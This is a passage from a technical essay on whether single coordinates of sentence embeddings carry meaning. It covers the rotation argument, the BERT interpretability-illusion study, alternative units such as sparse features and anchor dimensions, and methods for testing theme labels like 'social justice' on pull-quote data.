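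These results are for collections with many documents, where a burst appears as a word concentrated in a few of them. Joining 2,000 sentences into one document hides this concentration, because a word used twelve times in one article gets the same count as a word used once in each of twelve articles. A method that works well for classification also may not pick the right twenty words for a person to read.

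Someone who wants to keep TF-IDF can avoid much of the trouble with one change. The program can learn the document part from one set of texts and apply it to another, so it could learn from the 2,927 test articles and then score the three groups. Suppose "said" occurs in 2,000 of those articles, "fair" in 250, "embarrassed" in 60 and "slavery" in 15. The scores in the high group become:

| Term | Term part | Document part from articles | Score |
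|---|---|---|---|
| slavery | 3.48 | 6.21 | 21.6 |
| fair | 4.69 | 3.46 | 16.2 |
| embarrassed | 3.20 | 4.87 | 15.6 |
| said | 6.70 | 1.38 | 9.3 |

"Said" is now last by a wide margin. The score still doesn't compare the groups with each other, so an uncommon word spread evenly over all three could rank high. A z-score beside each term would identify such words.

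## Whether a single coordinate is a unit of meaning

The theme labels are based on the assumption that one coordinate represents one concept, or at least a few related ones. If dimension 294 mostly tracks social justice, a reader can learn something about the model from the label. But if the dimension mixes forty concepts, the method still returns twenty words, and a person reading them will probably find a theme.

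### The argument from rotation

The main argument against the assumption has three premises:

1. The training and use of an embedding model depend only on the cosine similarities between embeddings.
2. Rotating all the embeddings together leaves every cosine similarity the same.
3. Rotating them changes almost every coordinate.

If all three are true, nothing favours a model's coordinates over any rotated version of them. It would be a coincidence if one coordinate represented a single concept, because almost any rotation would mix that concept with others without making the model perform worse.

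The second and third premises are plain geometry. Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, the first measuring how political a sentence is and the second how emotional. Rotating every point by about 37 degrees gives

new first coordinate = 0.8 · politics − 0.6 · emotion

new second coordinate = 0.6 · politics + 0.8 · emotion

| Sentence | Politics | Emotion | New first | New second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
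| A (political, calm) | 5 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| B (emotional, not political) | 0 | 5 | −3 | 4 |
| C (both) | 5 | 5 | 1 | 7 |

The rotation doesn't change the cosine similarities, which are 0 between A and B and 0.71 between C and each of the other two. A search engine would therefore return the same results from either version. But the new second coordinate is highest for C, so a term list for its high end would mix political and emotional words. The new first coordinate separates calm political sentences from emotional sentences about other things, a distinction that is hard to name.

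The rotation preserves all the information about politics. Adding 0.8 times the new first coordinate to 0.6 times the new second gives 5, 0 and 5 again. A linear classifier that uses the whole embedding produces the same scores if its weights are rotated with the data. In the pull-quote study, a rotation would leave the linear model's AUC at 76.7 per cent, but it would replace the five best dimensions and their term lists with others.

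### How Sentence-BERT's training favours some axes

The first premise is false for the model in the pull-quote study. Reimers and Gurevych trained it to sort sentence pairs into three classes, according to whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. For two embeddings u and v, the classifier computes

softmax(W · (u, v, |u − v|))

|u − v| is the list of absolute differences between the two embeddings' coordinates, and softmax turns three totals into three probabilities. With 768 coordinates per embedding, the classifier has 2,304 inputs and W contains 6,912 weights. Reimers and Gurevych trained these weights together with BERT in a single pass over about a million pairs. They used cosine similarity only after training, to compare the embeddings.

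The weights for u and v can absorb a rotation, but those for |u − v| can't. In the example, A minus B is (5, −5), so |A − B| is (5, 5). Another pair of sentences with a difference of (5, 5) gives the classifier the same list. After the rotation, the two pairs give different lists, (7, 1) and (1, 7). No choice of weights can undo this in general, because taking absolute values removes the signs.

When Reimers and Gurevych left |u − v| out of the training input, the model's score on a sentence similarity test (the rank correlation with human ratings, multiplied by 100) fell from 80.78 to 66.04. They call |u − v| the most important component of that input.

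So training would favor axes on which the size of a mismatch helps to decide whether two sentences agree or conflict. For instance, a coordinate that differed between "the man is asleep" and "the man is awake" would be useful. This is some reason to expect meaningful coordinates, but little reason to expect one that represents discrimination or hard work.

Two other objectives in the same paper fit the first premise much better, because rotating the embeddings changes neither. One trains the cosine similarity directly to match a rating, and the other uses Euclidean distance to bring a sentence closer to a related sentence than to an unrelated one.

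Some recent models break the symmetry in another way. *Matryoshka* training makes the first part of an embedding useful by itself, so users can shorten the embedding. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) lists Gemini Embedding and Qwen3-Embedding among the models that have adopted it. A rotation that mixed early coordinates with late ones would undo this benefit. But if 256 is the shortest length used in training, a rotation within the first 256 coordinates would do no harm. The training therefore distinguishes some blocks of coordinates from others, but not the individual coordinates within a block.

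The network's design and training can also favour some axes. BERT's normalisation layers multiply each coordinate by its own learned factor. Adam, the optimiser that Reimers and Gurevych used, gives each weight its own step size, and its first step moves every weight with a non-zero gradient by about the same amount. If the gradient is (5, 0), that step moves only one weight. After the rotation, the same gradient is (4, 3), and Adam moves both weights about equally instead of in the ratio 4 to 3. Mean pooling doesn't favour any axes, because averaging rotated vectors gives the same result as rotating their average.

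Some evidence suggests that coordinates are unequal in practice. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* cites earlier work in which a few dominant coordinates skewed the similarities between token vectors. But a coordinate with unusually large values doesn't necessarily have a clear meaning. The rotation argument removes the default reason to trust single coordinates, and the reply to it gives a weak reason to trust some of them in this model, but neither establishes what a particular coordinate does.

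### The BERT illusion study

In the closest experiment, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for neurons with clear meanings in BERT's final layer, where a neuron is one of the 768 coordinates. They seemed to find many using a single collection of texts, but most of the patterns changed when they checked them against other collections.

Neuron 221 is their main example. Among questions from Quora, the ones with the highest activations were about the meaning of songs, with the titles in nested quotation marks. Among passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences began with a date and described an event, such as a pilot ramming a bomber in 1940. In novels, the top sentences described characters taking things out of a coat, pocket or briefcase. Anyone who saw only one of these lists could have labeled the neuron confidently.

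The full study used 624,712 sentences from four corpora:

- 164,246 questions from Quora
- 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset
- 203,736 items from a random sample of Wikipedia
- 198,085 sentences from online novels

Bolukbasi and colleagues took the ten sentences with the highest activations for each randomly chosen neuron. They did the same for random directions, and also drew sets of ten sentences at random. Two people read each set and noted any property the sentences shared, such as a topic or a similar length. The readers knew which corpus a set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-scoring or random.

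| Source of the ten sentences | Number | Both readers found a pattern (%) | Readers disagreed (%) | Sentences that fit the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of a neuron | 25 | 80 | 8 | 6.8 |
| Top of a random direction | 33 | 82 | 18 | 6.9 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14 | 38 | 5.1 |

(The last column is an average for the sets in which readers found a pattern.)

The neurons did no better than the random directions, as the rotation argument predicts, even though the model has normalisation layers that might have favoured some axes. But the samples are small. The paper's breakdown by corpus adds up to only 25 neuron results, with five to eight per corpus, so the true rates for neurons and random directions could differ by as much as 20 percentage points in either direction.

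The patterns also changed with the corpus. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora, after merging those that meant the same thing.

#### Where the patterns came from

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. First, each corpus occupies its own region of the embedding space, and a linear classifier could usually identify which corpus a sentence came from. The top sentences of two corpora can therefore lie far apart even when their activations on a neuron are similar.

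Second, BERT places similar sentences near one another, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to include a small cluster of related ones. To test this, the researchers compared the distances among a neuron's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours in the whole space. These distances overlapped more for neurons with a pattern (average score 0.026) than for those without one (0.010). The difference was clear for all corpora combined, but weaker for the two from Wikipedia.

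The third cause is that people see patterns that aren't there. One reader found 0.56 patterns per set and another found 1.6.

A few unusual sentences also appeared in the top ten for many neurons. In the Quora data, the 1 per cent of sentences furthest from the others filled 48 per cent of top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. The illusion remained when the researchers removed the most distant 10 per cent of sentences.

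Something similar could explain part of the overlap between the pull-quote term lists. Two unrelated dimensions would share about 28 of their top 2,000 sentences by chance (2,000² / 140,679 ≈ 28.4). If dimensions 476 and 312 share several hundred, "hard work" and "strong emotions" are partly two labels for the same text. Bohn and Ling did not report how many they share, but anyone with the embeddings could quickly count them.

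#### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish concepts by how they are laid out in the embedding space:

- A **global concept** has a direction. Starting anywhere in the space and moving that way, one finds more and more sentences about the concept.
- A **dataset-level concept** also has a direction, but the direction has this meaning only in the region that one collection of texts occupies.
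- A **local concept** is a cluster of similar sentences. No direction leads to steadily more of them.

A top-ten list can't distinguish these. Any of them can fill the end of a coordinate with sentences about mathematics, for example.

The researchers looked for global concepts by counting words, so this part of the study is much closer to the pull-quote method. They sorted each corpus by a neuron's activation, divided it into five equal groups, and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. They tested every neuron against each of the 915 tokens that occurred at least 100 times in each corpus. Only two of the 120 possible orders of five groups rise or fall steadily, so a word would show such a trend in a single corpus by chance 1.7 per cent of the time.

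| Number of corpora | Neuron-word pairs with a steady change in all of them (%) |
|---|---|
| One | 22.7 to 29.6 |
| Two | 7.4 to 10.9 |
| Three | 3.0 to 4.2 |
| Four | 1.9 |

Within one corpus, about a quarter of the pairs show a steady trend, far more than chance would produce. But a word that rose or fell steadily along a neuron in one corpus showed the same trend in a second corpus only 22 to 47 per cent of the time. The rates were highest between the two corpora that come from Wikipedia.

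Still, in 1.6 per cent of the pairs, the word rises in all four corpora or falls in all four. If the corpora were unrelated, the rates within each one would give only about 0.06 per cent. Some coordinates of BERT therefore track something that holds across questions, encyclopedia articles and novels, which is evidence of global concepts.

The token most often involved is the quotation mark, with steady trends along 125 neurons, followed by "can", "is", "are" and "was". Of the top twenty, only "god" could appear on a pull-quote term list, because the program in that study would discard the quotation mark as punctuation and the other eighteen as stop words. The method therefore omits almost all of the words with the strongest evidence of a global direction in BERT.

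#### How far the result applies to the pull-quote dimensions

The study used BERT without further training and represented each sentence by the vector of the opening [CLS] token. Bohn and Ling used a model trained on sentence pairs and averaged its token vectors. In Reimers and Gurevych's similarity tests, the [CLS] vector from untuned BERT scored 29.19, compared with 74.89 for the trained and averaged version. Training that depends on |u − v| could also have given some coordinates a more stable meaning, but no one appears to have repeated the experiment on the trained model.

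The pull-quote groups are also far larger than a top-ten list, so a single cluster of odd sentences can't easily fill one.

The choice of corpus is a problem for both studies. All of the pull-quote sentences come from four news outlets, so the term lists aren't enough to tell whether "social justice" is a global concept or holds only for news. This matters to anyone who wants to use the label for dimension 294 on reviews, fiction or legal documents, though it may not matter to an editor who wants to understand quotes in similar newspapers.

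A comparison with random directions would be easy to add. Someone could draw 768 random directions, fit a one-feature classifier to each, and see whether the best comes near the 65.4 per cent of dimension 483. Showing whether the coordinates have an advantage requires the actual embeddings, because real embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others, and the scores of the five best dimensions suggest that these dimensions overlap. If activations varied equally and independently in every direction, the best random direction would reach only about 53.5 per cent, but in real embeddings it could score far higher.

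### Later evidence that information is spread out

*Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, by Vivi Nastase and Paola Merlo, supports the idea that linguistic features lie in weighted combinations of coordinates. In a model called Electra, they compared the average of a sentence's token vectors with the vector of its opening marker. The two were almost at right angles (cosine similarity close to zero), but they performed about equally well on tests of grammar and meaning.

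Nastase and Merlo then trained a small network to recognise a sentence's phrase structure, such as a singular subject followed by a plural prepositional phrase. The network compressed each 768-number embedding to five numbers. When they trained it on one kind of sentence vector and tested it on another, it still worked well for Electra and BERT. The two kinds of vector evidently encode the structure in the same place, although cosine similarity shows no connection between them.

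This is good evidence that overall similarity misses a lot of what an embedding contains. It is weaker evidence against single coordinates being units of meaning, because the network could combine coordinates and the researchers did not compare it with one that couldn't. They also left out models trained for sentence similarity, such as the one in the pull-quote study.

Some properties are probably spread over more coordinates than others. Vijayakumar's (2022) survey, *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers*, reports that when researchers looked for the smallest set of neurons sufficient for a linguistic task, harder tasks needed more neurons. The tests of single dimensions described earlier also suggest this, since a property could need one coordinate or several hundred.

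If each concept had its own coordinate, removing a random half of the coordinates would erase about half of the concepts. When Takeshita and colleagues did this, performance fell by less than 10 per cent on 26 tasks. A concept shared among many coordinates would easily survive this removal. If it had equally good copies in three coordinates, the chance of losing all of them would be one in eight, and with ten copies it would be about one in a thousand.

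Models differ in how much performance they lose when their embeddings are cut to fewer dimensions. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that two large models that take an instruction along with the text lost very little classification performance when cut to eight dimensions, about 0.2 per cent of the original number. E5-large, an older kind of model, lost about 13 points when it kept 128 of its 1,024 dimensions. Scores fell more on retrieval and similarity tests than on classification.

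These cuts don't rule out that some coordinates have a clear meaning. Sorting texts into a few broad classes may require only a few concepts, and benchmark scores wouldn't drop if the embedding lost a coordinate for, say, medieval history. But the cuts make it unlikely that deleting dimension 294 would remove the concept of social justice from the embedding.

Consistent with this evidence, Reimers and Gurevych got roughly the same results when they repeated their similarity tests with Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between coordinates. Manhattan distance changes under rotation (the distance between A and B in the example falls from 10 to 8). It agrees closely with ordinary distance when the difference between two sentences is spread over many coordinates, and much less when most of it is in a few coordinates.

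### Other units of analysis

If a coordinate is a poor unit of meaning, an analyst can look for better directions in the same embedding or use a model that is built with named parts.

#### Independent components

Independent component analysis rescales the data so that every direction has the same spread, then looks for the rotation that makes the coordinates as statistically independent as possible. In the two-coordinate example, suppose that politics and emotion occur independently and that most sentences have little of either. The method can then find the original axes without labels, given enough rotated sentences, because most points with high values lie along those axes.

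Independent component analysis fails if the values follow bell curves, since a round cloud of points looks the same after any rotation. It also can't return more components than there are coordinates. The components it finds are statistically independent, which is only a proxy for being meaningful. Politics and discrimination often occur together in the news, so the method might split or combine them in ways no reader would.

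#### Sparse features and dictionaries

The features of a sparse autoencoder are another choice of directions. Some versions limit the number of features active at once, and others penalise the sum of their activations. The penalty makes these directions less arbitrary than coordinates. For sentence A, the penalty is 5 when the code is (5, 0) and 7 when it is (4, 3), although both codes have the same length. Training therefore tends to produce directions that describe typical texts with few active features, and rotating those directions would increase the penalty.

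In *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings*, Trifonov, Ganea and colleagues (2018) compared sparse and dense sentence embeddings on film dialogue and image descriptions. The sparse embeddings scored higher on an automatic measure of interpretability that came from research on whether the words of a topic belong together.

An autoencoder requires training a second network and examining many more features. The one for the news classifier described earlier had 6,144 features for 768 numbers. An autoencoder also reproduces the embedding only approximately, so its features miss some of the information. Each feature still needs a label, which can depend on the choice of example texts.

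Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, used a related method called dictionary learning. They rewrote each token's vector as a combination of a few directions, which they call atoms, and at the same time trained the combination to predict the word's grammatical role. The method suits mean pooling well. If z(t, k) is the amount of atom k in token t, and d(k) is the atom's direction, then

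sentence embedding ≈ Σₖ [average of z(t, k) over the tokens] · d(k)

An atom's share of the sentence is its average share across the tokens. As with a coordinate, you can't tell from the average whether one word or several contributed.

Only 64 atoms were enough to reveal useful structure in MiniLM, a small embedding model. Adjectives describing a noun, such as "technical" and "major", made up 92 per cent of the words for atom 58, and the words for atom 3 were mostly surnames. Nouns, verbs and proper nouns contributed most to the finished sentence embeddings.

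These atoms are clearer than most coordinates, but partly because the training rewarded them for matching grammatical labels, so their clarity doesn't show that the model would have organised itself this way without the labels. The method needs a label for every word, and Tehenan and colleagues tested it on only 20,000 sentences. Finding themes such as discrimination would require theme labels, which would leave less to discover.

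#### Embeddings with named dimensions

In *LDIR*, Wang, Shen and Huang (2025) name every dimension by defining it as the similarity to one text, called an anchor. They choose the anchors from a large collection to be far apart from one another. One anchor is the title of a paper about recognising names in text, and another is about antenna design. A new title about recognising names scored 0.76 on the first and 0.36 on the second.

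LDIR's values are cosine similarities, so unlike ordinary coordinates, they stay the same when the underlying embedding is rotated. With 500 anchors, LDIR scored 82.82 on similarity tests, compared with 85.93 for AnglE, the model that computes the similarities. The gap was larger in retrieval, where LDIR scored 46.68 and AnglE scored 56.19. An alternative that uses 9,614 yes-or-no questions scored 77.60 on similarity and 29.97 on retrieval.

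The names are also less informative than they look. A score of 0.76 shows that AnglE rates two texts as similar, but not why. Wang and colleagues accept that an answer to a question is more explicit. When they split the score into grammar, meaning, sentiment and inference, the average on three of the similarity tests was only 61.39.

*iBERT* (Anand, Alshomary and McKeown, 2025) changes the network so that each token has eight "sense vectors", and builds sentence embeddings from weighted mixtures of them. The unit of meaning is a whole vector, and its individual coordinates are not labelled. On a test of writing style with 45 contrasts, such as formal versus informal, the best version scored 38.3 per cent, compared with 31.6 per cent for an ordinary BERT trained on the same data.

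Removing sense 3 reduced the distance between texts with and without misspellings, or with and without normal capitalisation, by an average of 66 per cent, but hardly changed the distances for unrelated styles. Removing sense 7 reduced the distances for its own styles by only 7 per cent. Sense 2 covers humour, sarcasm, metaphor and offensive language, so even a unit that researchers designed to be interpretable can hold several concepts.

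Anand and colleagues had to train the model from scratch on about 750 billion tokens. The model also depends on good labels. When the training texts were labelled only by author, it scored 8.0 per cent or lower on a second style test, while ordinary BERT scored 27.5 per cent.

| Unit | Example of a result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Independent component | Can recover independent, non-bell-shaped sources | No guarantee that independence matches meaning |
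| Sparse feature | More interpretable than dense embeddings in Trifonov and colleagues' tests | A second network and thousands of features to label |
| Dictionary atom | 92 per cent of one atom's words are adjectives describing nouns | A grammatical label for every word |
| Anchor similarity (LDIR) | 82.82 on similarity, 3.1 points below its own encoder | 9.5 points lost in retrieval |
| Sense vector (iBERT) | 6.7 points above BERT on writing style | Training a model from the beginning |

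#### The classifier's own direction

For the pull-quote data, another option takes less work than any of these. A linear classifier on all 768 coordinates predicts pull quotes much better than the best single coordinate does. It gives each sentence a weighted sum of its coordinates, which is an activation along a direction. The test sentences can be sorted by this sum, and the rest of the procedure stays the same. The result doesn't depend on the choice of axes, and it describes what the classifier uses from the whole embedding to predict pull quotes.

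The classifier's first direction would probably combine politics, difficulty and emotion in one word list, because all three help the prediction. To separate them, the analyst could remove that direction from the embeddings, fit the classifier again, and repeat until the AUC approaches 50 per cent. A later list might still mix themes, but each direction would add something the earlier ones missed, which the five published dimensions may not do.

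## From term list to theme label, and how to test it

A reader could take the label "social justice" for dimension 294 to mean any of three things:

- The word claim: words such as "social justice", "cares" and "people" are common in the high group (here, the end of the dimension with more pull quotes).
- The response claim: the dimension responds to the theme, so a sentence about social justice gets a more extreme activation than a similar sentence about something else.
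- The prediction claim: the theme is the reason the dimension predicts pull quotes.

Bohn and Ling's procedure supports the word claim because it counts the words in each group. It only suggests the response claim, since those words could be common for another reason. It doesn't test the prediction claim, because no step checks whether the pull quotes in the high group are the sentences about social justice.

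Even the claim about words needs care. Every occurrence of "social justice" also counts as an occurrence of "social" and of "justice", yet neither word is on the list by itself. The phrase can outrank them only if the document part of its score is larger, so it must be missing from at least one of the other two groups. If it is missing from both, about ten occurrences could have put it on the list, perhaps all in one article.

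### How much of the AUC a theme could explain

The prediction claim has consequences that are easy to work out. Suppose a share q₁ of the pull-quote sentences in an article are about the theme, and a share q₀ of the other sentences. Let A be the AUC with which the dimension separates sentences about the theme from the rest. If the dimension has no other connection with pull quotes, its AUC for pull quotes is

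0.5 + (q₁ − q₀) · (A − 0.5)

Dimension 294 has an AUC of 63.5 per cent. Even if it picked out social justice perfectly (A = 1), the theme would have to be 27 percentage points more common in pull quotes than in other sentences to produce that AUC, for example 30 per cent against 3 per cent. With A = 0.9, the gap would have to be 34 points.

No one has published these shares, but such a large gap is hard to believe for a collection of mostly ordinary Canadian news. If the theme occurred in 6 per cent of pull quotes and 2 per cent of other sentences, it could raise the AUC to 52 per cent at most. A narrow theme can probably explain only a small part of the dimension's score, and the rest must come from something more common.

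### Quoted speech as a rival explanation

One candidate theme for dimension 294 is quoted speech. Its list includes "want", "really", "think" and "feel", which people use when they talk about their own views. The number of quotation marks in a sentence predicts pull quotes better than any single dimension does, and the density of personal pronouns predicts them nearly as well as dimension 294. The program deletes quotation marks and pronouns, so if the dimension responded to people speaking, its list would contain only the other words that speakers use.

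For example, a pull quote in a *Cosmopolitan* interview with a South Carolina prom king begins "I think so many people voted for me". After stop-word removal, its distinct words are "think", "people", "voted", "just" and "proud". Three of the five are on the list for dimension 294, although the quote is about a school vote. Two of the five top-scoring sentences that Bohn and Ling print also look like quoted speech. One contains square brackets, which editors use to insert words into a quotation, and another ends with a quotation mark.

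The formula can be used to estimate how much of dimension 294's score quotation could explain. Bohn and Ling found that an ordinary sentence is about three times as likely as a pull-quote sentence to have no quotation marks. If only the presence of the marks matters, that ratio and the AUC of 68.3 per cent for quotation marks imply that about 82 per cent of pull-quote sentences have them, compared with 45 per cent of the others. These percentages are rough, because the AUC compares sentences within articles and the ratio may not. For quotation to explain its whole score, dimension 294 would need to separate quoted from unquoted sentences with an AUC of 87 per cent. An AUC of 70 per cent would account for about half of its advantage over chance.

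The label "quotation" therefore needs a much less extreme assumption than "social justice", but it may not fully explain the list. Columnists and essayists also write "I think" and "we need" without quotation marks, and "said", which often accompanies quoted speech in the news, isn't on the list for dimension 294. "Conversational language" might be a better label, and in a newspaper such language would come mainly from quotations and interviews.

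All of this is a hypothesis drawn from the published numbers. To check it, someone could repeat the analysis using only quoted sentences:

1. Mark every test sentence that someone other than the writer is speaking. This must include interview answers and the middle sentences of long quotations, which often have no marks of their own.
2. Sort only these sentences by dimension 294, and form new high, middle and low groups.
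3. Compare the new term list with the old one, and recompute the AUC within each article's quoted sentences.

If quotation explains the dimension, the AUC should fall close to 50 per cent, and "want" and "really" should be about equally common at both ends. If "social justice", "cares" and "young people" remain at the high end and the AUC stays well above 50 per cent, the original label becomes more credible. An intermediate result would suggest that the dimension reflects both quotation and the theme in the original label.

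### How readily people find a theme

The twenty terms for dimension 294 could support several labels:

| Possible label | Terms that fit |
|---|---|
| Social justice | social justice, right, cares, difference, people |
| Advice about life and work | life, work, time, young people, important, need |
| People giving their opinions | think, feel, want, really, really important, sense, understand |

Someone who sees "social justice" fourteenth in the list may then take "right" to mean a legal right and "difference" to come from "making a difference". In an opinion about hockey, these words could come from "the right time" and "the difference between the two teams".

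Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, make a similar point about phrases in speeches to the US Congress. An earlier study found that "oil companies" was typical of Democrats, but the phrase alone doesn't show whether the speakers were praising the companies or attacking them. Their own method produced the label "criticizes oil companies or oil industry practices". For the general problem that people can't immediately interpret a list of words, they cite *Reading Tea Leaves*, a 2009 study of topic models by Jonathan Chang and colleagues. (A topic model sorts the words of a collection into themes, and its users also have to name each theme from a list of top words.)

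Word intrusion is a common test from topic-model research. The tester takes a few top words from one list, adds a word from elsewhere, and asks people to find the one that doesn't belong. If they can't pick out "scary" from "important, want, need, feel, scary", the list has no clear theme to them. Success shows that the words belong together, but it can't confirm that the dimension responds to their theme.

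Two further checks would show how much of a label comes from the reader. Several people could label the five pull-quote lists without seeing the published labels. They could also label a mix of real lists and lists made from random groups of sentences, without knowing which were real. The BERT illusion study found that readers sometimes agree on a pattern in random sentences, so some of the random lists would probably get confident labels too.

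Language models can also produce the expected theme regardless of the evidence. Gomez and colleagues gave Gemma the distinctive TF-IDF words from both ends of each of their 543 directions, along with four excerpts per end, and had it complete a description. For 84.9 per cent of the directions, it wrote that one group of reviews was more positive or negative. It did so for 82.1 per cent of the 106 directions that were nearly unrelated to the star ratings. They used a version of the model that had not been trained to follow instructions, which probably made the problem worse.

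They compared the words with a second interpretation that didn't depend on word counts. A small network learned to compress each review's activations into 256 numbers and reconstruct the review from them. The text it generated was often garbled, so they looked at the real reviews nearest to the average of each end. For the direction that seemed to separate computer accessories from audio equipment, the nearest reviews were about failed file transfers and memory at one end, and small speakers at the other.

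The agreement with the TF-IDF words is useful because the two readings could easily have differed, but Gomez and colleagues report it only for directions they checked by hand, so there is no success rate for all 543. They also describe their readings as correlational. For dimension 294, a comparable check would be to read fifty random sentences from the high group and count how many are about social justice.

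### Predicting activations from the label

If dimension 294 responds to social justice, someone who knows only the label should be able to predict its activations on new sentences. To test this, a person or a language model could rate several hundred sentences from 0 to 10 for how much they concern social justice, and the analyst would then correlate the ratings with the activations. None of the sentences should come from the 8,000 that produced the term list, because the label might fit those by accident.

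Even a correct label could correlate only weakly with the dimension, because the dimension has a value for every sentence and most sentences have nothing to do with the theme. Suppose 2 per cent of sentences are about social justice, and their activations average two standard deviations above the rest. The correlation would be 0.27, which would support the response claim, but the theme would account for only about 7 per cent of the dimension's variance.

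In detection scoring, which Paulo and colleagues introduced, a rater predicts only which texts activate the feature. For dimension 294, the rater would get 100 high-scoring sentences and 100 others, in random order, and use the label to sort them. Guessing would be right half the time. Sorting high sentences from low ones would be easier than sorting them from random ones, so a report should give both results.

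Testing all five published labels on all five dimensions would also help. If "discrimination" sorted the sentences for dimension 294 as well as "social justice" did, the label would be too vague to distinguish the dimensions. This could easily happen because the term lists overlap so much.

Paulo and colleagues compared several automatic scores with human ratings of 81 descriptions. The rank correlation was 0.59 for detection and 0.60 for the more expensive method of predicting the strength of each activation. It was highest, at 0.69, for fuzzing, in which the rater checks whether the right words in a passage are marked. At the prices they used, detection with an open model cost \$588 for 100,000 features. At that rate, testing labels for both ends of all 768 dimensions would cost about \$9.

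#### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

The choice of score can determine which label ranks highest. Suppose 1,000 of the 140,679 test sentences are about social justice, and 300 of these are in the high group. Suppose also that 40,000 express an opinion, and 1,600 of these are in the high group.

| Measure | "Social justice" (%) | "Opinion" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the high group that fits the label | 15 | 80 |
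| Share of the label's sentences that are in the high group | 30 | 4 |
| F1, which combines these two shares | 20 | 8 |
| Detection accuracy, high against other sentences | 57 | 76 |

Someone who checked only the high group would choose "opinion", which also gets the higher detection score. "Social justice" gets the higher F1, because most opinions aren't in the high group. Neither label is good in this example, since "social justice" describes too little of the high group and "opinion" also describes far too many texts outside it.

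Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 such scores in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They took the correct labels for neurons in image and language models and damaged them in two ways. In the missing-labels test, they randomly removed half of the examples marked as fitting the concept. In the extra-labels test, they also marked wrong examples as fitting, as many as there were right ones. A reliable score should fall in both tests. For neurons with a known function, they also measured how well each score ranked correct descriptions above wrong ones, with 1 meaning a perfect ranking.

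| Score | Fell with missing labels (% of neurons) | Fell with extra labels (% of neurons) | Known neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4 | 99.9 | 0.88 |
| F1 | 93.7 | 99.8 | 0.81 |
| AUC | 95.0 | 59.2 | 0.77 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7 | 53.7 | 0.80 |
| Share of top examples that fit | 98.7 | 0.0 | 0.67 |
| Difference in average activation | 59.8 | 99.3 | 0.70 |
| Correlation on top and random examples | 87.8 | 60.3 | 0.66 |

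Only correlation, cosine similarity, F1 and two related scores passed both tests. Most failures came from rare concepts. If a concept fits one sentence in 1,000 and matches the neuron exactly, adding one wrong sentence per 1,000 reduces AUC from 100 to 99.95 per cent, but F1 from 100 to 67 per cent.

These results concern AUC as a score for labels, so they don't undermine using it to rank dimensions by how well they predict pull quotes. The results do affect detection scoring, because accuracy on equal numbers of active and inactive passages is a form of balanced accuracy. For dimension 294, correlation on a random sample of sentences is the safest choice. Cosine similarity passed the tests but changes with a neuron's average activation, which is a problem for embedding dimensions whose average isn't zero.

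Passing both tests is a minimum requirement. Oikarinen and colleagues used correct labels for the tests, but a rater who misunderstands "social justice" could make any of the scores inaccurate.

### Editing sentences and writing new ones

Ratings of existing sentences can't separate social justice from whatever else tends to come with it. An edit can, because it changes one thing and leaves the rest of the sentence alone. The best design for dimension 294 would vary both the theme and the style of speech. Here are four sentences of equal length, with invented activations:

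| Style | About equal rights | About parking |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | We really need equal rights here. (1.1) | We really need more parking here. (0.9) |
| Report | The council discussed equal rights yesterday. (0.4) | The council discussed more parking yesterday. (0.1) |

Changing the theme from parking to equal rights adds 0.25 on average, while changing the style from report to speech adds 0.75. With these numbers, the dimension responds to both but mostly to style. A real test would need fifty or more sets of four, with varied topics and ways of speaking, so that no single word determines the result. Scoring the same sentence with and without quotation marks would show the effect of the marks.

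Another option is to write new sentences from the label. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*, automated this in a method called SASC, short for Summarize and Score. It can explain anything that turns a text into a single number, so it would work for one dimension of an embedding:

1. Run every three-word sequence from a collection of texts through the model, and keep the 50 with the highest activations.
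2. Give a language model 30 of these at random, and have it write five candidate descriptions.
3. For each candidate, have the language model write ten sentences that fit the description and ten that don't.
4. Subtract the average activation of the second ten from that of the first ten, divide by the standard deviation, and choose the candidate with the largest result.

Step 1 measures the activation of each n-gram directly. The pull-quote procedure uses TF-IDF, which counts n-grams in high-scoring sentences and can therefore pick up words that have no effect on the dimension.

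Singh and colleagues tested the method on 54 artificial modules, each built to respond to a known theme such as mathematics or sports. The baseline summarised the top n-grams in the same way but did not include the test on new sentences.

| Condition | SASC correct (%) | N-gram summary alone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| N-grams from relevant texts | 88 | 75 |
| N-grams from an unrelated collection | 67 | 54 |
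| Noise added to the activations | 68 | 46 |

The test on new sentences improved the results every time, and most when the activations were noisy. An unsuitable collection of texts reduced accuracy by about 21 points, with or without the test. These modules were also easier for SASC to explain than dimension 294 would be, because each had a single theme that a short phrase could describe.

They then applied SASC to 1,500 directions that dictionary learning had found in BERT. For directions that people had already described, SASC's descriptions scored higher than the human ones 61 per cent of the time. SASC chooses its descriptions by this same score, so the result doesn't show that people are worse at the task in general.

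For dimension 294, ten sentences of each kind are too few. If activations within each set have a standard deviation of 1, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.45, so a score of 1 could be partly due to chance. With 100 of each, the standard error falls to 0.14. The sentences in the two sets should also be similar in length, because with mean pooling, activations vary more for short sentences.

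This kind of test is biased towards narrow labels. If the dimension responds to all talk of fairness, sentences about civil rights marches will also score high, so the label "civil rights marches" will pass even though it is too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues found this problem in evaluations based on generated text. They also classed SASC's score as close to the difference in average activation, a measure that failed their missing-labels test.

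### Splitting an activation over its tokens

Mean pooling allows a test that needs no raters or new texts. Since a sentence's activation is the average over its T tokens, token t contributes exactly

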